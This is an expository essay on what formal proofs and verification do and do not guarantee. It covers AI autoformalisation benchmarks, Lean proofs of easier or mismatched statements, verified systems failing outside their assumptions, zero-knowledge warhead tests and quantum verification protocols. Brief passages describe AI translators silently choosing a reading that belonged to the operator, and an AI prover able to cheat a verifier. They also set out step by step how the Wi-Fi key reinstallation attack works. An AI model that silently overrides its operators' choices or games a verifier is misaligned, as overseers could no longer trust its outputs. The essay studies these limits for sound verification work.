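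A proved theorem follows from any statement, since one can prove the theorem and ignore the statement. All proved theorems are therefore logically equivalent, and in principle the two checks could never catch a true theorem that was the wrong one. They work in practice because the benchmark fixes the proofs in advance and most are very short, with a single Lean command enough for 77.1 percent of them. Such a proof will usually succeed only if the system's statement has nearly the same content as the shadows. Two mathematicians independently judged the accepted outputs of six systems and agreed with every match that the checks reported. The checks missed about 7 percent of the outputs that the mathematicians considered correct.

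The shadows come from a reference version of the theorem. A language model drafted some of these references, and mathematicians reviewed them all. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its reference. They also used an older benchmark, ProofNet, but left out 31 percent of its problems because the references had known faults. The reference is the P′ of the regress, and its faithfulness depends on the mathematicians' judgement. This method works well for comparing AI systems, but it is less useful for a new conclusion from an advanced AI, because people who already had a reliable formal version could ask the AI to prove that version.

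The failure rate also depends heavily on the material. On ProofNet's shorter, undergraduate-level theorems, the share of outputs Lean accepted averaged only 2.1 percentage points above the share that matched the intended meaning.

### AI systems as reviewers

If there is no reference, a second AI system could compare the formal statement with the original text. Han and colleagues tried this with three models that voted three times each. The mathematicians agreed with fewer than a quarter of the panel's approvals, and the panel approved fewer than a tenth of the correct statements.

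Model judges have done better in other tests. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 formal statements and definitions by hand. GPT-5.2 judged 80 percent of the statements and 86 percent of the definitions correctly. They then used a cheaper judge, which had judged 75 percent of the statements correctly, to measure autoformalisation on material from 103 graduate textbooks. The best systems they tried formalised 9.8 percent of theorem statements and 16.7 percent of definitions correctly. These systems were smaller than the best ones in ShadowBench, and the judge's errors affect the figures.

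In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI reviewers doing most of the checking. For one of the books, it claimed to have formalised 56 percent of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at that book and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error.

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, asked whether AI reviewers can also identify what is wrong. Four experts spent about eight person-months on their benchmark, FaithAlign. They took 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, added the definitions and conventions each pair relies on, and linked each phrase to the Lean code that expresses it. They marked each link as faithful or unfaithful, including cases where something on one side had no counterpart on the other. They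 found at least one defect in 296 of the pairs.

One of these defects comes from a linear algebra textbook. The author says early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, and a later theorem is about spaces over F. The Lean version in ProofNet covers only the complex numbers. Someone who read the theorem without that definition would see nothing wrong, and ProofNet's experts had accepted the Lean version.

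GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models at locating defects. Its overall verdicts had an average accuracy of 93.1 percent over faithful and unfaithful pairs, but it identified every defect in only 34.3 percent of the defective pairs, and in only 4.5 percent of those with two or more. Most of the missed defects were in passages that the models never linked to the right piece of code, so the models had more trouble finding a defect than judging it. On average across the models, nearly two thirds of the defects were still undetected after a model had made three attempts.

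A reliable warning that something is wrong is already useful to someone who needs a correct statement, because they can fix one defect and have the statement checked again. But they may assume the list of defects is complete and stop after fixing everything on it.

Feng and colleagues also tested ambiguous cases by withholding the surrounding text and any stated assumptions from 146 pairs. For 85 of these, the experts decided that the correct verdict was *undecidable*, because the Lean version was faithful under one reasonable reading and unfaithful under another. Astra gave that verdict only 28.2 percent of the time. Usually it adopted one reading without saying so and gave a definite verdict. Once the missing context was restored, it judged both readings correctly in 96.9 percent of cases, so its errors didn't come from misunderstanding the mathematics.

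The engineer has this problem with "one valve or the other", and should ask the operator which reading was meant. An AI translator that picks a reading without saying so has made a decision that belonged to the operator, and Lean will check the formula just as strictly whichever reading the translator picked.

### Proofs of an easier or a conditional statement

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs the Erdős Problems website, which collects questions posed by Paul Erdős. One case of Problem 124 is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. The general question covers all sets of bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 do here. In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave a formal version of the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from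 the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof, and Lean accepted it.

The formal version allowed the zeroth power of each base, which is 1, and this makes the problem easy. If all the powers are listed in order of size, then for any number x on the list, the powers of each base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these amounts for all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Each number on the list is therefore at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones, so every positive integer is a sum of numbers on the list, each used at most once.

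In 1996 Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question, which excludes the zeroth powers and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without the zeroth power, 1, each base contributes less, so the total can fall short of x − 1 and the short argument no longer works. That question was still open when Aristotle's proof appeared. Erdős had also stated the problem elsewhere without making clear which powers he meant, so the formal version matched one possible reading. Lean had checked a correct proof, but mathematicians who knew the history had to point out that it did not settle the harder question.

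A Lean proof can also establish less than it seems to because of what it assumes. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. A counterexample refuted the conjecture in 2026, but a Lean proof of the counterexample took a deep theorem as a hypothesis instead of proving it. Lean therefore certified only that the counterexample works if the theorem holds.

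Assuming a theorem as a hypothesis in Lean, instead of proving it there, is a legitimate way to divide the work, and any reader can see the hypothesis. But someone still has to check that mathematicians have proved the theorem and that the hypothesis states it correctly. An error in the statement may make the hypothesis false, and anything follows from a false hypothesis.

The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit alleges a different kind of mismatch in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026). OpenAI had announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The official problem description excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes properties of the resulting theory. Woit says the released Lean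 code proves exactly this kind of existence. If he is right, OpenAI's description of the code could be misleading even if the code has no errors.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI published a formal proof in Lean and a paper arguing that it need not, because the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. This work has raised separate questions about whether the Lean proof follows the paper's argument and whether the theorem answers the question people cared about.

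Bastounis and colleagues, who raised the first question, begin with a much simpler example. Someone claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and argues from the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it supplied a proof with the correct factorisation. Lean accepted the proof, which showed that the claim was true but not that the original argument was sound.

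They found two places where OpenAI's Lean proof differs from the paper. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. The second difference is in how the two proofs bound the effect of pressure in the fluid. They use different methods and get different bounds, and the Lean bound involves a quantity that does not appear in the paper's. The people who found these differences argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper is right, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

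OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, according to the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. In the same article, Anders Hansen, one of the three critics, says he thinks the Lean code does accurately reflect a solution.

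The mismatch therefore does little to weaken the claim that the theorem is true. A person who formalises a proof by hand may also settle for a weaker bound when it is enough. The mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to learn the method or use the paper's lemma elsewhere, since Lean has not checked the lemma as the paper states it.

Checking that a formal proof follows a written argument is also far more work than checking the statement it proves. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues mention, is 13 million lines long, while the theorem itself fits on one. A reader has to understand only that line and the definitions it uses to know what Lean has certified, but has to compare the code with the written proof throughout to know whether they match. AI can help once a person knows where to look. When the critics asked GPT-6 Astra about a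 specific lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

The second question would remain even if the paper and the code matched line by line. OpenAI's proof uses an outside force on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows this, according to *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays reporting by Scientific American. But many mathematicians care more about a fluid with no outside force, and the proof leaves that case open. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes the proof as apparently eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

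Here the gap is between the prize problem's official wording and what people wanted to know, so a perfect translation of that wording into Lean would have preserved the loophole. Mathematicians had examined the wording for 26 years, and it is far more exact than most requirements people write for machines.

### Bugs in the checker

People also found bugs in Lean's proof checker in 2026. Such bugs can be very serious because the checker is part of the trusted base, but the remedies are well understood. Programmers can fix the code and rerun old proofs. Users can also run a proof through a second checker, written by other people in another programming language. A false proof then passes only if both checkers have errors that let it through, which is less likely the more independent they are.

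A second checker does not catch a wrong statement. It would have correctly accepted Aristotle's proof of the easier Erdős problem. To guard against wrong statements, people can write them before anyone has a proof, and other people who did not build the prover can examine them. Lean's main mathematical library already contains a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and many people could inspect it before anyone claimed a proof.

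In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved that hypothesis, with a Lean proof that he did not yet fully understand. On the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reported soon afterwards that no one outside the two teams had yet reported confirming that either formal statement matched the real problem.

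## How far a guarantee about a model reaches the physical system

Even a faithful formal statement about a machine is proved only for a model of the machine, so it is certain to hold for the real machine only if the model's assumptions do. The newsletter Computer Things notes that most properties people prove about software have the form "assuming Y is true, X is also true". For example, one way to find a name in a long list is to look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. The proof that this works assumes that the list is in alphabetical order. If it isn't, the search may miss a name that is on the list, even though the proof is correct.

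### The probability that the argument is wrong

When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, they have calculated its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

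P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose engineers have proved that a reactor's shutdown system fails with a probability of at most one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their model is wrong in a way that matters. The first term is then less than one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of P(X | not A), the probability of failure if the model is wrong, which could be as high as 1 because the proof puts no limit on it. The overall bound is about one in a thousand, a million times the proved figure. Proving a failure rate of one in a trillion instead would lower the bound by only about one part in a million.

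This bound is the worst case. Ord and colleagues give an example in which a catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and they set that probability at one in a thousand too. The total is then just over one in a million. The more accurate figure depends on what goes wrong. If the model has the diameter of one pipe slightly wrong, the shutdown system will probably still work, but P(X | not A) may be close to 1 if an attacker is searching for mistakes in the model to exploit.

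A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculations may contain a mistake. Machine-checked proof mainly protects against the third, and it helps more when the calculations are longer. Extrapolating from dosing errors in hospitals, Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. At that rate, thirty calculations have about a 3 percent chance of containing a mistake. If the theory and the model each have a one in a thousand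 chance of being inadequate, checking the calculations by machine lowers the total chance of failure from about 3 percent to 0.2 percent. Better checking cannot reduce the remaining 0.2 percent, because it comes from the theory and the model.

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the nuclear test on 1 March 1954 produced 15, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an error that rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

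A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. A particle collider in the United States ran for five years on the basis of a safety report that treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such collisions are harmless. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was still tiny.

Repeating an interactive proof reduces its soundness error but not a modelling error, because every run uses the same model. Copies of a machine that rely on the same model also share its errors. If each of a thousand reactors has an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one. If they all rely on a model that has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, probably none will fail because of it, but there is a small chance that all will fail together.

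### Verified systems that failed outside their assumptions

Experience with verified software gives some idea of where assumptions fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers and have machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading and testing the code.

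| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could lead a tool to pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications and test conditions | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
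| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | |

Many of the bugs came from a false assumption about the environment the system runs in. Chapar's algorithm required a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the system used a connection that can lose or duplicate messages. An old message that arrived a second time could overwrite newer data.

To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property they meant to prove did not cover repeated requests, but a bank using the altered program could still process a customer's payment twice.

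The absence of bugs in the protocols is good evidence for verification, since they are notoriously hard to implement and even mature unverified systems have many protocol errors. The bugs were concentrated in the parts next to the verified code, which are typically only a few hundred lines long. However, three research prototypes are too few to show how often verified systems fail.

Almost everyone who used Wi-Fi was exposed to attack despite proofs about its security. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that researchers had proved that this key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption method is secure. For over a decade the only known attack was guessing the password, but Vanhoef then found one that works without learning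 the key.

1. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message. It also sets a packet counter to its starting value.
2. For each packet, the phone uses the key and the counter to produce a stream of random-looking digits, which it combines with the text. This is safe only if it never uses the same stream twice.
3. The attacker blocks the phone's reply to the third message, so the access point sends that message again.
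4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter. Its next packets use the same streams as before.
5. If the attacker knows the text of one packet, comparing it with the encrypted version reveals the stream, which then decrypts the other packet.

Both theorems were still true. The proofs about the key did not model when a device installs it, so they could not rule out a second installation. The model was easy to repair once people knew what was missing. Other researchers later built a model that included the installation step, found the attack in it, and proved that certain countermeasures prevent it.

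*What the Proofs Assume*, published by the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel, states that the proofs do not cover about 340 lines of hand-written machine-level code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and that they assume the hardware works as the model predicts. The proof that programs cannot read one another's secrets also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers say they know this is false, because the proof does not cover leaks through timing.

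Processor attacks such as Spectre leak secrets through timing. A program's secret can affect which data the processor keeps in its fast memory. A second program can then time its own memory accesses and infer the secret from the delays, without reading the first program's memory. A model that describes the contents of memory but not how long it takes to read them does not include this leak.

*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work to prove that seL4 can prevent these leaks. The proofs depend on processor features that most current hardware at least partly lacks, such as an instruction that clears all the fast memory close to the processor core. The verification work led the researchers to ask for different hardware, because no proof about the software could make up for the missing features. They now have an experimental processor with the features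 they need.

People still disagree about what a proof covers. The preprint *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that use formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant, were in the verified specifications and proofs.

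In February, Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of his company's libcrux, one of the two libraries. Kobeissi reported the four in a revised version last updated in June. The two still partly agree, because Bhargavan also reports that, over nine years, an older verified library had two errors in its specifications and more in the unverified code around it. He says that developers still have to review and test verified libraries.

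In another case from 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program in Lean, and proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program with another AI agent, which ran more than 105 million tests. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but a file with an absurdly large size in its header could crash the program through the unverified code that reads headers. The tests also exposed an error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. When given an enormous size, the runtime reserved about 23 bytes of memory and could then write past the end of them.

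In all these cases, the assumptions concerned code, networks and processors that people had designed. A person can check a few hundred lines of unverified code by reading it, but checking a claim about what an object is made of requires measuring the object.

### A zero-knowledge test of nuclear warheads

Arms control treaties have mostly counted missiles and bombers, because inspectors had no reliable way to confirm that a country was dismantling real warheads. The country will not let inspectors look inside a warhead, since that would reveal the design. Earlier proposals relied on an *information barrier*, a device that would measure the warhead in detail but display only whether it passed. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that such devices are complex and hard to certify. The host country must be sure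 that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged the display.

Their alternative, published in *Nature* in 2014, borrows from *zero-knowledge proofs*, which are interactive proofs that reveal only that the claim is true. The host presents a reference item, which both sides accept as a genuine warhead, and a test item that the host claims is identical to it. The test has four steps.

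1. The host secretly prepares two arrays of neutron detectors. Each detector contains droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host preloads both arrays with a "negative" of the reference item, with many bubbles where few neutrons would pass through the item and few where many would.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which item.
3. They direct a beam of high-energy neutrons at each item. As Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) explains, the material absorbs or scatters some neutrons, and the detectors add those that get through to the preloaded count.
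4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the items are identical and the host preloaded the arrays honestly, the count in every detector is what it would have been with no object in the way.

Suppose an unobstructed beam would produce 5,000 bubbles in each detector, the number that Glaser (2015) used in simulations. At one detector, the reference item lets through enough neutrons for 2,000 bubbles, so the host preloads 3,000. A genuine test item adds 2,000, for a total of 5,000. The total is the same at every other detector, so the image contains no information about the warhead's shape. Random variation is about the square root of 5,000, or 71 bubbles. If a fake item lets through enough neutrons for 2,600 bubbles, the total is 5,600, far more than chance would explain.

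A dishonest host might preload one array with the negative of the fake. Both items pass if the inspector puts that array behind the fake, and both fail if the inspector puts it behind the reference item. The host has to guess where the inspector will put it, as the dishonest prover had to guess the verifier's coin flips in the 1985 example. The host has a 1/32 chance of guessing right five times in a row, so Glaser gives the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

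*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, 2016) reports an experimental version. If the test item differs enough from the reference, features of the difference appear in the image. The test is then no longer zero-knowledge, but this does not harm a host who presents genuine items.

The protocol certifies that the test item affects the neutron beam in the same way as the reference item. Nobody has to write a formal definition of a warhead or predict how one absorbs neutrons, because the reference item, or *template*, takes the place of the definition. This avoids an inaccurate model, but it means that the inspectors must trust several things that the random choices do not test.

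The template's origin matters most, because two identical dummies would pass every round. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) proposes a related test and describes it as a comparison with a "previously authenticated template". Someone has to authenticate that template by other means. Inspectors might choose a warhead without warning from a missile on active duty, reasoning that a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with dummies. They would then have to guard it until the test. Their confidence that the template is real would depend on a judgement about military strategy and on the guards, and further rounds of the protocol would not increase it.

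The inspectors also have to trust the detectors. If a dishonest host supplied containers with 5,000 permanent bubbles and no working droplets, any object would pass. The inspectors could pick some detectors at random and expose them to a neutron source of known strength, but they would then have to trust the source and whoever calibrated it.

Finally, they rely on physics to rule out a different object that affects the beam in the same way. A fake made of other materials might match the reference from one direction. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment that makes such a match harder by using slower neutrons, whose absorption depends strongly on the isotope, and measuring the objects at several angles. The host keeps the design secret by placing a filter of unknown composition in the beam. Inspectors can work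 out at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter, and one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would make that information useless to them.

### Blockchain oracles

Financial software has the same problem. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Some blockchains run *smart contracts*, programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Suppose a contract pays a farmer insurance if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June. Any computer on the network can rerun the contract, or check a short cryptographic proof that somebody ran it correctly. But none of them can measure the rain, so the contract needs an outside service to supply the figure. Programmers call this service an oracle too. If it reports 12 millimetres when 35 fell, the network will run the contract correctly and pay the farmer money the insurer does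 not owe her.

If the weather station digitally signs its figure, nobody can change it later without detection. But the signature is no evidence that the rain gauge was working or that the farmer had not covered it.

Designers can reduce the risk by collecting several reports. If a contract takes the median of seven, three false reports cannot push the result outside the range of the four honest ones. This protection disappears if all seven services copy their figures from the same gauge. The contract can also require each service to pay a deposit, which it loses if its report is found to be false. The deposit deters cheating only if it is larger than the likely gain, and somebody still has to find out how much rain fell to judge whether a report is false.

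The warhead inspectors are better placed than the insurer's computers because they take part in the measurement. They choose the arrays and watch the beam pass through the objects, while a blockchain receives only a number.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Engineers can monitor some assumptions while a system runs. A program that searches a sorted list can first check that each entry comes after the previous one. A phone can refuse to install a key it is already using, which is essentially how manufacturers repaired the Wi-Fi flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar monitoring for AI systems that rely on a world model.

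Very low failure rates are hard to monitor directly. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, engineers would need about three billion uses without a failure. Ord and colleagues suggest checking the model against smaller, more common events that it also predicts. Suppose the model of a cooling system implies that a valve sticks briefly once in 10,000 openings. Over 100,000 openings, the engineers should see about ten such events. If they see sixty, they know the model is wrong, perhaps years before a serious accident.

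Monitoring cannot detect a failure that leaves no trace in the measurements. For example, a program can extract another program's secret through timing while reading only its own memory and a clock, both of which are permitted. Engineers also have to know which measurements to take, and a warning is useful only if there is still time to act on it.

Conservative models help when a system is too complicated to describe exactly. In the work on seL4, the system clears the processor's fast memory when it switches between programs and always waits for the longest time a switch could take. The proof then needs only an upper limit on the delay, although the computer spends time waiting. Predicting how long each switch takes would require a detailed account of how the processor manages its fast memory, which manufacturers may not want to publish.

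A cautious value for a quantity in the model does not protect against something that the model omits. The Castle Bravo designers' highest estimate of the yield was twice their lowest, and the actual yield was almost twice their highest. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing conservative assumptions with independent arguments, models and measurements.

They give a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as a good example. It made three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails. The first was that any black holes the machine produced would quickly evaporate. The second was that, if they did not, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged black holes from natural collisions would already have revealed any danger. The third was that, if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume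 the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if there is even a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake that undermines both, the chance that both fail is at least a hundred times higher. Two models built from the same data could easily share such a mistake, so a second measurement with different instruments may be more useful than a second model.

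## Checking that a quantum device really computes

Testing a model against measurements requires first working out what the model predicts. For large quantum systems, this could take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists have therefore designed interactive proofs that test such systems without predicting exactly what they will do. These proofs are the most developed attempt to check a claim about the physical world by interactive proof.

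Quantum mechanics is the physics of atoms, electrons and light. A quantum computer stores data in *qubits*, which may be single ions or small superconducting circuits. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, but beforehand it can be in a *superposition*, a combination of the two. A full description of n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each string of n zeros and ones. For 500 qubits, that is more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. An ordinary, or *classical*, computer cannot store that many numbers.

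### Testing a theory whose predictions are too costly to compute

Aharonov and Vazirani (2012), in *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*, asked whether anyone could test quantum mechanics on large, complicated systems. Some of its predictions agree with experiment to within one part in a trillion, but those experiments involve systems simple enough for people to calculate the result. More complicated systems might behave differently. An experimenter could use a quantum computer to calculate the prediction, but she would then be assuming what the experiment was meant to test. If no observation of complex systems could count against the theory, it would not be falsifiable for them.

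Factoring was already a known exception. Peter Shor had found a fast way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers. An experimenter cannot predict which factors the machine will print, but she can multiply them and see whether she gets the original number. Few other problems have answers so easy to check.

Aharonov and Vazirani proposed to generalise this with *interactive experiments*, in which the quantum system plays Merlin and the experimenter plays Arthur. The experimenter performs several experiments, some chosen at random, and checks the results against one another. If the results pass these checks, she has good grounds to believe the original result was what quantum mechanics predicts. If they fail, either the theory is wrong or somebody set up the apparatus badly. Physicists face the same ambiguity when an ordinary experiment fails.

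The experimenter needs a protocol in which a quantum computer can answer every question and a classical computer can check the answers. Every problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently is in PSPACE, so by IP = PSPACE it has an interactive proof, and sum-check is enough to give one. But the honest prover in sum-check has to count the solutions to hard problems, which researchers believe quantum computers cannot do efficiently. Even a perfectly working quantum computer would therefore fail the test. Daniel Gottesman asked in 2004 whether a protocol exists that a quantum computer could pass and a classical computer could check, and the question was still open in 2012.

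### A verifier with a few qubits

Dorit Aharonov, Michael Ben-Or and Elad Eban had found a partial solution for a verifier who can handle three qubits of her own. The idea is easiest to understand when she only wants an untrusted company to store qubits for her.

1. She takes a qubit of data and adds a check qubit set to 0.
2. She scrambles the pair with a randomly chosen operation, which she keeps secret, and sends it to the company.
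3. When she gets the pair back, she reverses the scrambling and measures only the check qubit. If it is no longer 0, somebody has altered the pair.

The company doesn't know how she scrambled the pair, so any attempt to change the data has about an even chance of disturbing the check qubit. If it tampers with many pairs, she will almost certainly notice.

The verifier could turn this into a computation by retrieving the qubits a pair at a time and performing each step herself, but Aharonov and Vazirani admit that this "seems like cheating". In the full protocol, she first encodes the data with a secret code. The company then runs the computation on the encoded qubits without knowing the code, and she keeps track of how each step changes the code. Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi proposed another protocol, in which the verifier needs only one qubit.

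The verifier has to trust her own small device and believe that quantum mechanics describes a few qubits accurately. That is reasonable, since physicists have tested the theory most thoroughly on small systems. She also assumes that the theory's general mathematical framework applies to the company's machine, even if the machine is too noisy to maintain large superpositions. The protocol extends her confidence from small quantum systems to large ones.

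### Two devices that cannot communicate

Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani showed that a verifier with no qubits can check two quantum devices that cannot communicate. Their protocol builds on a test that the physicist John Bell devised in 1964. In a common version, the verifier sends each device a random bit, and each replies with a bit. The devices win if their replies differ when both received a 1, or match in any other case. Classical devices can win at most 75 percent of the time, for instance by always replying 0. Devices that share *entangled* qubits, whose measurement results are correlated in a way no prior agreement could reproduce, can win about 85 percent of the time.

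Reichardt and his colleagues proved that devices winning nearly this often must be measuring particular entangled states in particular ways. The verifier can therefore mix the steps of a computation with rounds of the game, so that neither device can distinguish the two.

A Bell test depends on three conditions.

- Neither device learns the other's question before it replies. Light takes a microsecond to travel 300 metres, so if the devices are that far apart and both reply sooner, no signal can have passed between them.
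- The verifier counts every round. Suppose two classical devices agree on a list of guesses about the first device's questions, and that device claims a fault whenever its guess is wrong. If the verifier discards those rounds, the second device knows the first one's question in all the others, and they win every time.
- The questions are random, and the devices have no advance information about them.

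Physicists can arrange this in their own laboratories. But a customer who rents quantum devices over the internet has to trust the provider to run the test properly, as Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*.

### How Mahadev's protocol works

Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, answered Gottesman's question with a protocol for one quantum device and an entirely classical verifier.

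The verifier turns the claimed answer into a list of simple tests on small groups of qubits. A state that does well enough on these tests exists only if the answer is correct, and an honest device can then prepare one from the stages of its computation. The tests need only two kinds of measurement. A *standard* measurement shows whether a qubit is 0 or 1, and a *Hadamard* measurement shows how the two parts of a superposition combine. The verifier can't measure qubits herself, so she has to make the device measure them and prevent it from reporting made-up results.

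Mahadev uses functions for which it is hard to find two inputs with the same output. Squaring modulo 15 is a small example. Both 2 and 7 give 4, because 49 is 4 more than 45, a multiple of 15. Such a pair is called a *claw*. Anyone who has both inputs can find a factor of 15, since 7 − 2 is 5. With a modulus hundreds of digits long, finding a claw is as hard as factoring the modulus, but someone who knows the factors can easily work out both inputs from the output. Secret information of this kind is called a *trapdoor*. Quantum computers could factor the modulus, so she uses functions based on a different problem.

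1. For each qubit, the verifier secretly decides which measurement she wants. For a Hadamard measurement, she sends a function in which every output comes from two inputs, one beginning with 0 and the other with 1. For a standard measurement, she sends a function in which every input has its own output. The device cannot tell the two kinds apart.
2. The device applies the function to a superposition of inputs, with the qubit as the first digit. It measures the output and sends the result, y. This commits it to a state. If every input has its own output, y already determines whether the qubit is 0 or 1. If y has two inputs, the qubit is still in a superposition.
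3. The verifier now chooses at random between two rounds. In a test round, she asks for a standard measurement of everything that is left and checks that the reported input really gives y.
4. In a Hadamard round, she asks for a Hadamard measurement instead. Where y has two inputs, the result is scrambled in a way that depends on both, and she uses the trapdoor to unscramble it. Otherwise she ignores the reply and reads the qubit's value from y.
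5. She uses the values from the Hadamard rounds in her list of tests and accepts the answer if the state does well enough.

The device must send y before it knows which round will follow. It also cannot steer the unscrambled result, because that would require knowing something about both inputs. Mahadev proves that if a device always passes the test round, no efficient observer can tell its reported measurements from real measurements of some quantum state.

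The proof assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve *learning with errors*, the problem of finding secret numbers a and b from equations such as 3a + 5b = 9 modulo 17, where each right-hand side may be slightly wrong. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors build up as the equations are combined, and nobody knows an efficient method. Mathematicians call this a lattice problem because it amounts to finding the point in a regular grid nearest to a given position, in hundreds of dimensions.

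Unlike sum-check, Mahadev's protocol is sound only against devices that cannot solve the learning with errors problem, so an AI system that discovered a fast way to solve it could cheat. If a device cannot solve the problem, it passes one run with a false answer with probability at most 3/4, as *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) states. Its chance of passing fifty runs in a row would be less than one in a million.

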